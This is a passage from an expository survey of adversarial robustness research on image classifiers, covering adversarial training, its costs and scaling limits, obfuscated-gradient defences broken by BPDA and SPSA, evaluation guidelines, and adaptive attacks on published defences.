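*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an experiment that disproved that explanation. The researchers removed the variety by making every PGD change use the full budget on every pixel, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.64%, compared with 50.48%). They argued that a random start helps because it shrinks the average change, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain one-step training with a step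 of 7/255 did as well as the version with a random start. The random start only raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD fell to 0%.

They also recorded a collapse around the 23rd pass through the data, when accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gradient at an image also stopped resembling the gradient at random points nearby. Their method, GradAlign, penalizes differences between these gradients, and it prevented the collapse even at large budgets. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) points to a different mechanism, the ability to recover from a collapse. In its experiments, one-step training without a random start stayed robust when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

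### What the protection costs

Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so Wong and colleagues estimate that training with N steps typically takes N times as long as ordinary training. Faster schedules reduce the total time but don't remove the need for extra passes.

Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 87.3% in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Tsipras and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable.

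A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose one strong feature matches the label 90% of the time and an attacker cannot change it. A hundred weak features each lean towards the label by 0.2 on average, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Their average has the same lean but a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it gives the right label 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.4 against the label, the average is right only 2.3% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Designers have to choose between higher accuracy without an attack and robustness to one, and more training data would not remove that choice.

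Photographs may not be like this. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues argued that the conflict could come from the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same label everywhere within the budget, even where the altered picture has come to show something else. Part of the loss in accuracy was clearly avoidable, since a larger robust network trained on more data reached 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024. But the best ordinary classifiers are close to 100%, and researchers were still measuring the gap in July 2026, when *VanillaBench: The Hidden Accuracy Cost of Adversarial Robustness* appeared.

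Adversarial training also leads to robust overfitting. Ordinary deep networks can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) showed that training an adversarially trained network past a certain point keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images while raising it on attacked test images. Stopping early reduced the robust error of one CIFAR-10 network from 31.1% to 28.4% at an L2 perturbation limit of 128/255. With early stopping, the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time, so part of the newer methods' apparent advantage had come from when training stopped.

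The protection also depends on the budget and norm used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3 per pixel. It seemed to hold up well against L2 changes, but the evidence came from PGD, which relies on gradients. A filter that sets dark pixels to zero also makes their gradient zero, so PGD could easily have missed adversarial examples there. Tramèr and colleagues warned that even the strongest guarantees then available for MNIST did not extend to kinds of attack not used in training.

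### More data and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which is few for a network that must also handle every change within a budget. Researchers added new images of the same ten classes, produced by generative models. By early 2024, the best networks trained this way kept about 71% accuracy at 8/255, up from Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%. The 71% was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

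Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which has this form for perfect synthetic images:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

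N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E stays constant. Worse synthetic images raise both B and E.

The formulas implied that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same computation as the previous record, a network with 79 million parameters beat one with 267 million by about a percentage point. A larger run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%, a gain of about three points, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

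The formulas also predict that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The exact figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate about a billionfold beyond the largest run. The slow growth in accuracy is better supported, because the trained networks already show it.

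To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Three people labelled these images and were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

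This weakens an assumption behind the whole test, that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. But all three people belonged to the research team, and the attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. Bartoldson and colleagues also reported that their network scores 79.49% once the invalid images are left out. They had checked only the images it got wrong, so this correction could only raise its score. (A later section covers whether robust networks categorise images as people do.)

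Progress since then has been slow. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues) still listed a 2024 method, with 75.28%, as the best on the public ranking.

### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

Habibi and colleagues report a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit's state is a direction that shifts towards those of neighbouring units over several rounds, which might stop a small disturbance from growing. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns the labels. Training took about 1/358 of the computation that Bartoldson and colleagues used.

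The oscillators start in random states, so the same image can produce different outputs. Habibi and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack-rand, a version for randomised models, and averaged the gradients over 20 random starts, as in expectation over transformation. This version has only two attacks, both gradient-based, while the standard one has four, including one that needs no gradients. They ran the gradient-free attack separately, and the network kept 81.81% accuracy, more than it kept under AutoAttack-rand. They took this as a sign that the gradients were informative, because when gradients are masked, gradient-free attacks often reduce accuracy more than gradient-based ones.

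In their transfer test, PGD examples made for a separate ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the headline figure. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, as it did on Mądry and colleagues' networks. When the transferred attack does better, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same pattern in Inception v3, where gradient masking caused it.

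When the transfer attack is included, robust accuracy in Habibi and colleagues' own tests is at most 70.59%. That is also below the 71.29% of the earlier randomised defence they claim to beat, though they did not test that defence with the same transfer attack. They tested only on CIFAR images and concede that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the result further.

The effect of oscillator dimension also calls for caution. The robust network uses two-dimensional oscillators. With four-dimensional oscillators and otherwise the same settings, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell from 76.63% to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators are too tightly coupled for an attack to exploit. The results would look the same if gradient attacks failed to find adversarial examples that do exist for the two-dimensional network. A transfer attack,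 which would test the two-dimensional network on adversarial examples made for the four-dimensional one, would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report one.

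## Nine defences at ICLR 2018 and the problem of misleading gradients

An attack that follows gradients can fail because a network is robust or because its gradients are useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) investigated which explanation applied to defences in papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

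In a talk about the work, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 accepted papers on defences. They tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Those they left out included ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box robustness, and two defences with certificates. Seven of the nine relied on misleading gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference, according to a blog post with the same title, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018).

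### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Tramèr and colleagues had shown that a network can learn to mask its gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for a narrower case, in which the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable. They found three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They arise when a defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or when the arithmetic breaks down, as it did in defensive distillation.
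- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence alters the image or the network at random. A slope from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps, so a hundred steps with slopes of 0.9 give 0.00003, and a hundred with slopes of 1.1 give about 13,800.

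The table shows the results for each defence without any adversarial training that its designers also proposed. The images come from ImageNet for input transformations and random resizing, from MNIST for Defense-GAN, and from CIFAR-10 for the rest. A dash means Athalye and colleagues give no claimed figure.

| Defence | Mechanism | Gradient problem | Claimed accuracy | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
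| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from parts | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbours | Shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
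| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also keeps the scores of clean and altered images close | None | 16% | no reduction |

The range for Defense-GAN covers several models. Most of the L∞ tests allowed changes of about 8/255, but the 16% for cascade adversarial training comes from a test that allowed about half that.

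### Skipping a step on the backward pass

Many of these defences process the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Write g for the processing and f for the classifier's score. By the chain rule:

slope of f(g(x)) = slope of f at g(x) × slope of g at x

If g rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the few values where the rounded result jumps, such as 0.45. The product is therefore zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

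But g has to leave the image roughly unchanged, or the classifier would fail on clean images. Rounding also rises by 0.1 whenever its input rises by 0.1, so its average slope is 1 even though its slope at almost every point is 0. Replacing the second factor with 1 gives:

slope of f(g(x)) ≈ slope of f at g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the full defence on the forward pass, which computes the scores, and treats g as the identity on the backward pass, which computes the slopes. If g does not resemble the identity, the backward pass can use any smooth function close to g instead.

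In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, every pixel is 0.5, and the label changes from A to B when the score falls below zero. If a defence first rounds the pixels to the nearest 0.1, the true slopes are all zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixels. With BPDA, the slopes are the weights, so the attacker lowers pixels 1 and 3 and raises pixels 2 and 4 by 0.04 per step.

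| Step | Pixels 1 and 3 | Pixels 2 and 4 | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.3, 0.7 | −0.6 |

Two of the four steps change nothing, but the direction is right and the label flips. The defence has a small effect, raising the change the attacker needs from 0.125 to a little over 0.15 per pixel.

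The example also shows why the forward pass must keep the real defence. An attacker who ignored rounding would stop at a shift of 0.13, where the undefended score is −0.04. Rounding turns those pixels into 0.4 and 0.6, so the defended score is 0.2 and the label is still A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

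Thermometer encoding is a finer version of the rounding example. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Their own attack on the encoded values left the model with 50% accuracy. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 1% at half the perturbation budget and 0% at the full budget.

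The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training against their own attack and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then used BPDA to reduce it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had learned to resist a weak attack, so the encoding made the training less effective.

### Randomness and purification

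Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at random within a black frame. This gave 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. Combined with ensemble adversarial training, the defence ranked second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would consider every pattern at once, but that this was "computationally impossible". They instead tested an attack on 21 fixed patterns, under which Inception v3's accuracy was 32.8% at worst.

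With expectation over transformation, an attacker needs only a fresh random sample at each step and doesn't have to go through all the patterns. Athalye and colleagues used it to get their chosen wrong label on every image, counting an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. They concluded that the earlier attack had fitted its 21 patterns too closely.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) proposed defences that combined randomness with steps that have no useful gradient. One transformation discarded random pixels and rebuilt the simplest image consistent with the rest. Another, image quilting, replaced small patches with similar patches from clean photographs. An attack combining BPDA with averaging defeated both.

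PixelDefend tries to purify an image before classification. It uses a generative model to estimate how probable the image is, then changes the pixels one after another, within a limit, to make it more probable. Its designers dismissed an attack on the whole system because they expected the gradient to vanish over so many steps. With BPDA, the attacker treats the purification as the identity when computing the gradient, and so never has to differentiate through those steps.

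Defense-GAN was harder to break. It searches for the input z of an image generator G that produces the picture G(z) closest to the image, then classifies that picture. Athalye and colleagues first attacked an ideal version in which the search always succeeds. That version leaves any picture the generator can produce unchanged, so an attacker can search over z for an adversarial picture and compute gradients through the generator only once. The attack succeeded every time, with changes less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

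However, the real search is imperfect and changed these pictures enough to undo the attack. BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of images. Part of Defense-GAN's resistance therefore came from a flaw in its search. Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST because its designers had not shown that it worked on CIFAR-10.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking. Several had already appeared in the defence papers.

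- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so it should not do worse unless it gets stuck. In Xie and colleagues' first test, the defended Inception v3 kept 65.1% accuracy against a small one-step attack and 98.3% against DeepFool. Part of that gap has another cause, because DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works, and even a slight resizing can undo such a change.
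- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can use any black-box method too, so extra knowledge should never hurt. Transferred examples left the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding with 67% accuracy, compared with 80% under its designers' white-box attack.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed. Without a limit, the attacker could turn the image into a picture of something else, so every classifier that gives more than one label must fail. An unlimited attack by Defense-GAN's designers fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time.
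- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Random changes are usually far less effective than changes along a good gradient, so if 100,000 random tries succeed where the gradient fails, the gradient is probably misleading.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker. Every change within a small budget is also within a larger one, and the larger one adds new options. Guo and colleagues noted that accuracy with image quilting hardly fell as the changes grew, and presented this as a strength.

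These signs are grounds for suspicion, but a defence without them may still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues said the list might not cover every case, although every masking defence they knew of showed at least one sign. Researchers soon used the list as a test for defences to pass. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, complained of researchers who argued at length that their defences did not mask gradients when they did. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the five signs could not settle whether a defence worked by masking gradients, especially if it added random noise.

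### The defenders' side

Some of the disagreement was about what the attacker knows. Guo and colleagues ran their main tests in a "gray-box" setting, where the attacker has the network's weights but does not know that the defence transforms the images. They told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger if the attacker lacked complete information about the quilting process. They may be right, but in their paper they faulted other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle and argued that a good transformation is hard to attack even for someone who knows it. The white-box test was therefore a fair test of their claims.

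Uesato and colleagues reduced the denoising network's accuracy from 75% to 0%. Its designers had also used "white-box" for an attacker unaware of the defence, though they acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner would call such an attacker oblivious. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) responds that the oblivious attacker was meant only as an extremely weak opponent, and that many earlier defences already resisted one. A serious attacker would at least consider that a defence might be present.

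The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours grow inside the network. Its inventors replied that they had proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples and had never meant it as a defence. They had, however, built an attack against it and reported that the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues fooled the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples made without any reference to it. It accepted 97% of these, compared with 98% of normal images.

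One objection exposed a mistake in the test of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off units at random, keeps the most active ones most often, and averages the output over many runs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the implementation Athalye and colleagues attacked had left out the averaging. Dhillon had helped invent the defence, and Carlini, who wrote the faulty implementation, took sole responsibility for the error. Against the correct version, the original attack reached its target on fewer than half of the images, even after 10,000 steps.

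Dhillon and Carlini then looked for the warning signs. Examples made for the undefended network reached their target 70% of the time, more often than the white-box attack did. This led them to use BPDA, applying the random pruning only on the forward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The, original conclusion about the defence was therefore correct, although the published evidence for it had been wrong for more than two years. They found the error only because both teams had released their code. They also warned that BPDA does not always help, because it follows an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack less effective.

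Arguments over the threat model have continued. In a dispute over the defence Sabre, its designers said their claims did not cover attacks that don't use gradients. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) replies that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it and look only at the loss.

### Why adversarial training kept its claims

Mądry and colleagues' network has no rounding step, randomness or purification, so ordinary gradient attacks can work on it, and they succeed on about half of the images. Mądry and colleagues had also tested for all the behaviours on the list. Athalye and colleagues found no attack that lowered the reported accuracy of 45.8%. The network's accuracy was 47% under their attack, slightly higher only because the attack was a little weaker.

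Guo and colleagues had objected that adversarial training leaves the network differentiable and so open to attack. But differentiability helps anyone measuring a network's robustness, because a failed attack is then stronger evidence that the network is robust. Athalye and colleagues noted, however, that adversarial training was difficult on ImageNet.

The claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was modest. The method had 16% accuracy under attack, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method at the same perturbation budget.

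### A check that needs no gradients

Uesato and colleagues were finishing their own study when the ICLR results appeared, and had reached similar conclusions by different means. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true adversarial risk and the risk the attack measures. To reduce that gap where gradients were useless, they used an older optimisation method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which needs only the loss:

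1. Draw a random pattern v in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. Measure the loss at x + hv and at x − hv, for a small probe size h.
3. Divide the difference by 2h and multiply the result by v to get a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average the estimates from many patterns, take a step, and return to the budget.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains that each estimate takes two runs of the network, whatever the size of the image. Testing each value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph separately would take 301,056 runs. Single estimates are noisy, so Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 patterns per step, which took 16,384 runs.

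With the rounding defence, a probe of 0.01 around 0.5 still produces no change. A probe of 0.06 moves every pixel past a rounding threshold, and the average estimate is 1.67 times the weights, so it points in the right direction. If the probe is wide enough, SPSA can therefore detect a slope that the exact derivative misses.

The table shows accuracy under the kind of attack the designers had used and under Uesato and colleagues' attacks. The budget is 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

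| Defence | Images | Original kind of attack | New attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, one of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Averaged gradients |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

The PixelDefend figures come from only 100 images because each attack took so much computation, and a longer search might have found more failures. The starting figure is higher than the 46% in the earlier table because the settings and the attack differed.

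Against the adversarially trained network, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, and there should have been many such images if the network were masking its gradients. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", since SPSA can miss adversarial examples too. But two teams had now attacked the same network with different methods, and neither had lowered its score. Other researchers adopted the check. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported that a newer adversarially trained network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

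## Thirteen defences re-tested in 2020 and how an attack is fitted to a defence

By 2019, researchers had broken many defences and kept finding the same testing mistakes. In February of that year, Carlini and colleagues collected these mistakes in a set of guidelines. His colleagues included Papernot, who had invented the defensive distillation that Carlini broke, and Mądry, who had developed a form of adversarial training that had not been broken. Each item on their checklist would have exposed the flaw in several published tests.

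### What the guidelines ask for, and why

A defence needs a threat model because otherwise nobody can prove it wrong. Enough counterexamples would refute the claim that a network keeps 50% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 8/255, whereas "this network resists small changes" is too vague to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a defence's claim. If a defence claims to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

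A threat model may also let the defender keep a secret, as cryptography does with keys. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the model. Fresh random noise for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

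Designers should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that defence. Researchers tune attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may stop those attacks by accident. Carlini and colleagues tell designers to ask what attack could defeat their defence, and then to try it. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner studied such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they regretted not making that purpose explicit.

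An attack also has to run until it stops improving, because hardly any real attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. At a budget of 8/255, gradient attacks on photographs generally converge within 1,000 steps, though in some cases researchers have needed a million. A simple check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds on more images, it had stopped too early.

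Several other checks look for faults in the attack:

- Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. At an L∞ budget of 0.5 it has to, because an attacker can turn every image solid grey.
- Use attacks that really differ. PGD and the basic iterative method are almost the same apart from PGD's random start, so adding one to the other reveals little.
- Compare attacks with and without gradients image by image, as well as by their averages.
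- Remove the defence and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, the fault lies in the attack.
- Try any new attack on a model known to be weak, since it is easy to invent an attack that never works.
- Release the code and the trained model. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as they did attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every item, and Mądry and colleagues' network does not satisfy all of them.

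### How the thirteen fared

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better testing habits had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, the researchers included only one. They reported on every defence they chose, regardless of the result.

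According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. However, they note that three of the thirteen papers they re-tested had no explicit adaptive analysis. Although most of the designers had tried to defeat their own defences, all thirteen defences proved weaker than claimed.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for eight of the defences. The perturbation budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01. The earlier EMPIR figure comes from a test with a larger budget, 0.1, so the new attack lowered accuracy further with smaller changes to the images.

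| Defence | Idea | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains each class towards a fixed centre | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Each network supplies one digit of a code for the class | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
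| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The last three defences kept substantial accuracy, but probably mostly because of adversarial training. Mixup inference was added to an adversarially trained network that scored 42.5% without it. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same kind of network over 40%. K-winners-take-all eliminated almost all the benefit of adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding at ICLR 2018, a network trained against a weak attack doesn't learn to resist a strong one.

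The other five defences need different measures. One had a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. The new attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network. Another, the only one not designed for images, detected altered speech recordings by transcribing part of each recording separately and comparing the transcripts. Fooling the speech recogniser alone took a median change of 41 sound levels out of 65,536, and fooling the detector as well took 46. The new attacks fooled the remaining three, two detectors and a generative classifier, every time on CIFAR-10.

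Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the designers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the results were accurate.

### Smoothing a jagged loss

K-winners-take-all replaces the usual activation function, the rule that decides which signals a layer passes on. It keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can sharply change what the next layer receives. For example, if k is 1 and a layer produces 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, the next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the first two values into 2.94 and 2.95, the next layer receives 0, 2.95 and 0.

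The designers wanted this effect. As an image changes, the loss stays roughly level, jumps, and stays level again, like an uneven staircase. The gradient measures only the slope of the current step, so it doesn't show whether the loss rises or falls beyond that step.

In their own test, the designers assumed that if gradient attacks failed, black-box attacks would fail too. They tried adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy, which they called the strongest black-box attack. But two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally, and a transferred attack often needs much larger changes to the image than a direct one. The designers also ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat them from new starting points.

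Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped about, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then looked at the slope over a wider area:

maximise the average over random r of loss(x + δ + r, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here r is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Averaging over the noise smooths the separate steps into a slope that an attack can follow. The attack takes a lot of computation because it uses 20,000 noisy copies of the image for each of its 100 steps, or two million in all. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

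### An ensemble and an attack that stopped too early

Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for assigning different probabilities to the wrong classes. If one network leans towards "cat" when its confidence is low and another leans towards "truck", it should be hard to fool both with a single change.

The designers tested many attacks, but several were nearly identical to PGD and used the same settings of ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original image, such an attack reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. The results also looked odd, because at a budget of 0.02 the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network.

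Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that would mask gradients, so they kept the ordinary loss and only improved the search.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

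PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards. The other attack starts from a misclassified image far away and follows the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original. It succeeded on images where PGD had repeatedly failed, which is why the guidelines recommend using attacks that work in substantially different ways.

### A detector that adds noise

The 2019 paper *The Odds are Odd* described a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. The detector measures how far the predicted class leads another class in raw score, adds random noise to the image, and measures the lead again. If the lead drops too much, it rejects the image.

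The made-up numbers below show why ordinary attacks fail. Assume that the detector rejects any image whose lead drops by more than 3.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD example | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Smallest-change example | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |

PGD pushes the lead as high as it can, so the lead can drop a long way. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just over the boundary, where noise easily flips the label. The designers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD over the noise, but it kept PGD's objective and so still produced abnormally confident examples.

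An example that passes the detector needs ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore copied the scores of a real image:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

Here x′ is the altered image, xₜ is an unaltered image from another class, and z is the list of raw scores. The designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none. They expected the method to work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are harder to match to those of another class.

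### Simple attacks on the weakest part

The new attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had used. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent and made the attack more complex only when it failed, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack fails.

The generative classifier, for example, was a complicated defence that combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. The researchers compared the four terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. The CIFAR-10 version also passed every image through a standard network first. Changing an image so that this network's output matched its output for an image of another class fooled all the later stages, including the detector.

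The other detector accepted an image only if noise barely changed the prediction and a short attack could change its label. Its designers had attacked it using a loss with four terms that are hard to satisfy together. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a very confident adversarial example and blended it with the original image. If the blend was too far from the boundary, they moved it closer, and if noise changed its prediction too much, they moved it farther away. This binary search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the examples.

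Even a simple loss can let an attack improve its objective without bringing the label closer to changing. In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has a detector, and the highest detector score decides the label. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, raising both by 4 improves the attacker's objective from 3 to 7 but leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and maximised its lead over all the others. In the example, that lead stays at −2, so the attack gains nothing from raising both scores. Once the chosen class was ahead, they raised its score further so that the defence would not reject the image. With this loss, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

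None of this required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how researchers used existing tools. They advised against copying their own attacks as templates, arguing that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

### Six signs of a failing attack

Fitting an attack by hand takes skill, so other researchers looked for ways to detect a bad test automatically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defined six measurements that a program can make before, during or after a gradient attack.

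| Indicator | What it detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty step on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more on average very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Keep the best result |
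| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries had a bug called "silent success". The code returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

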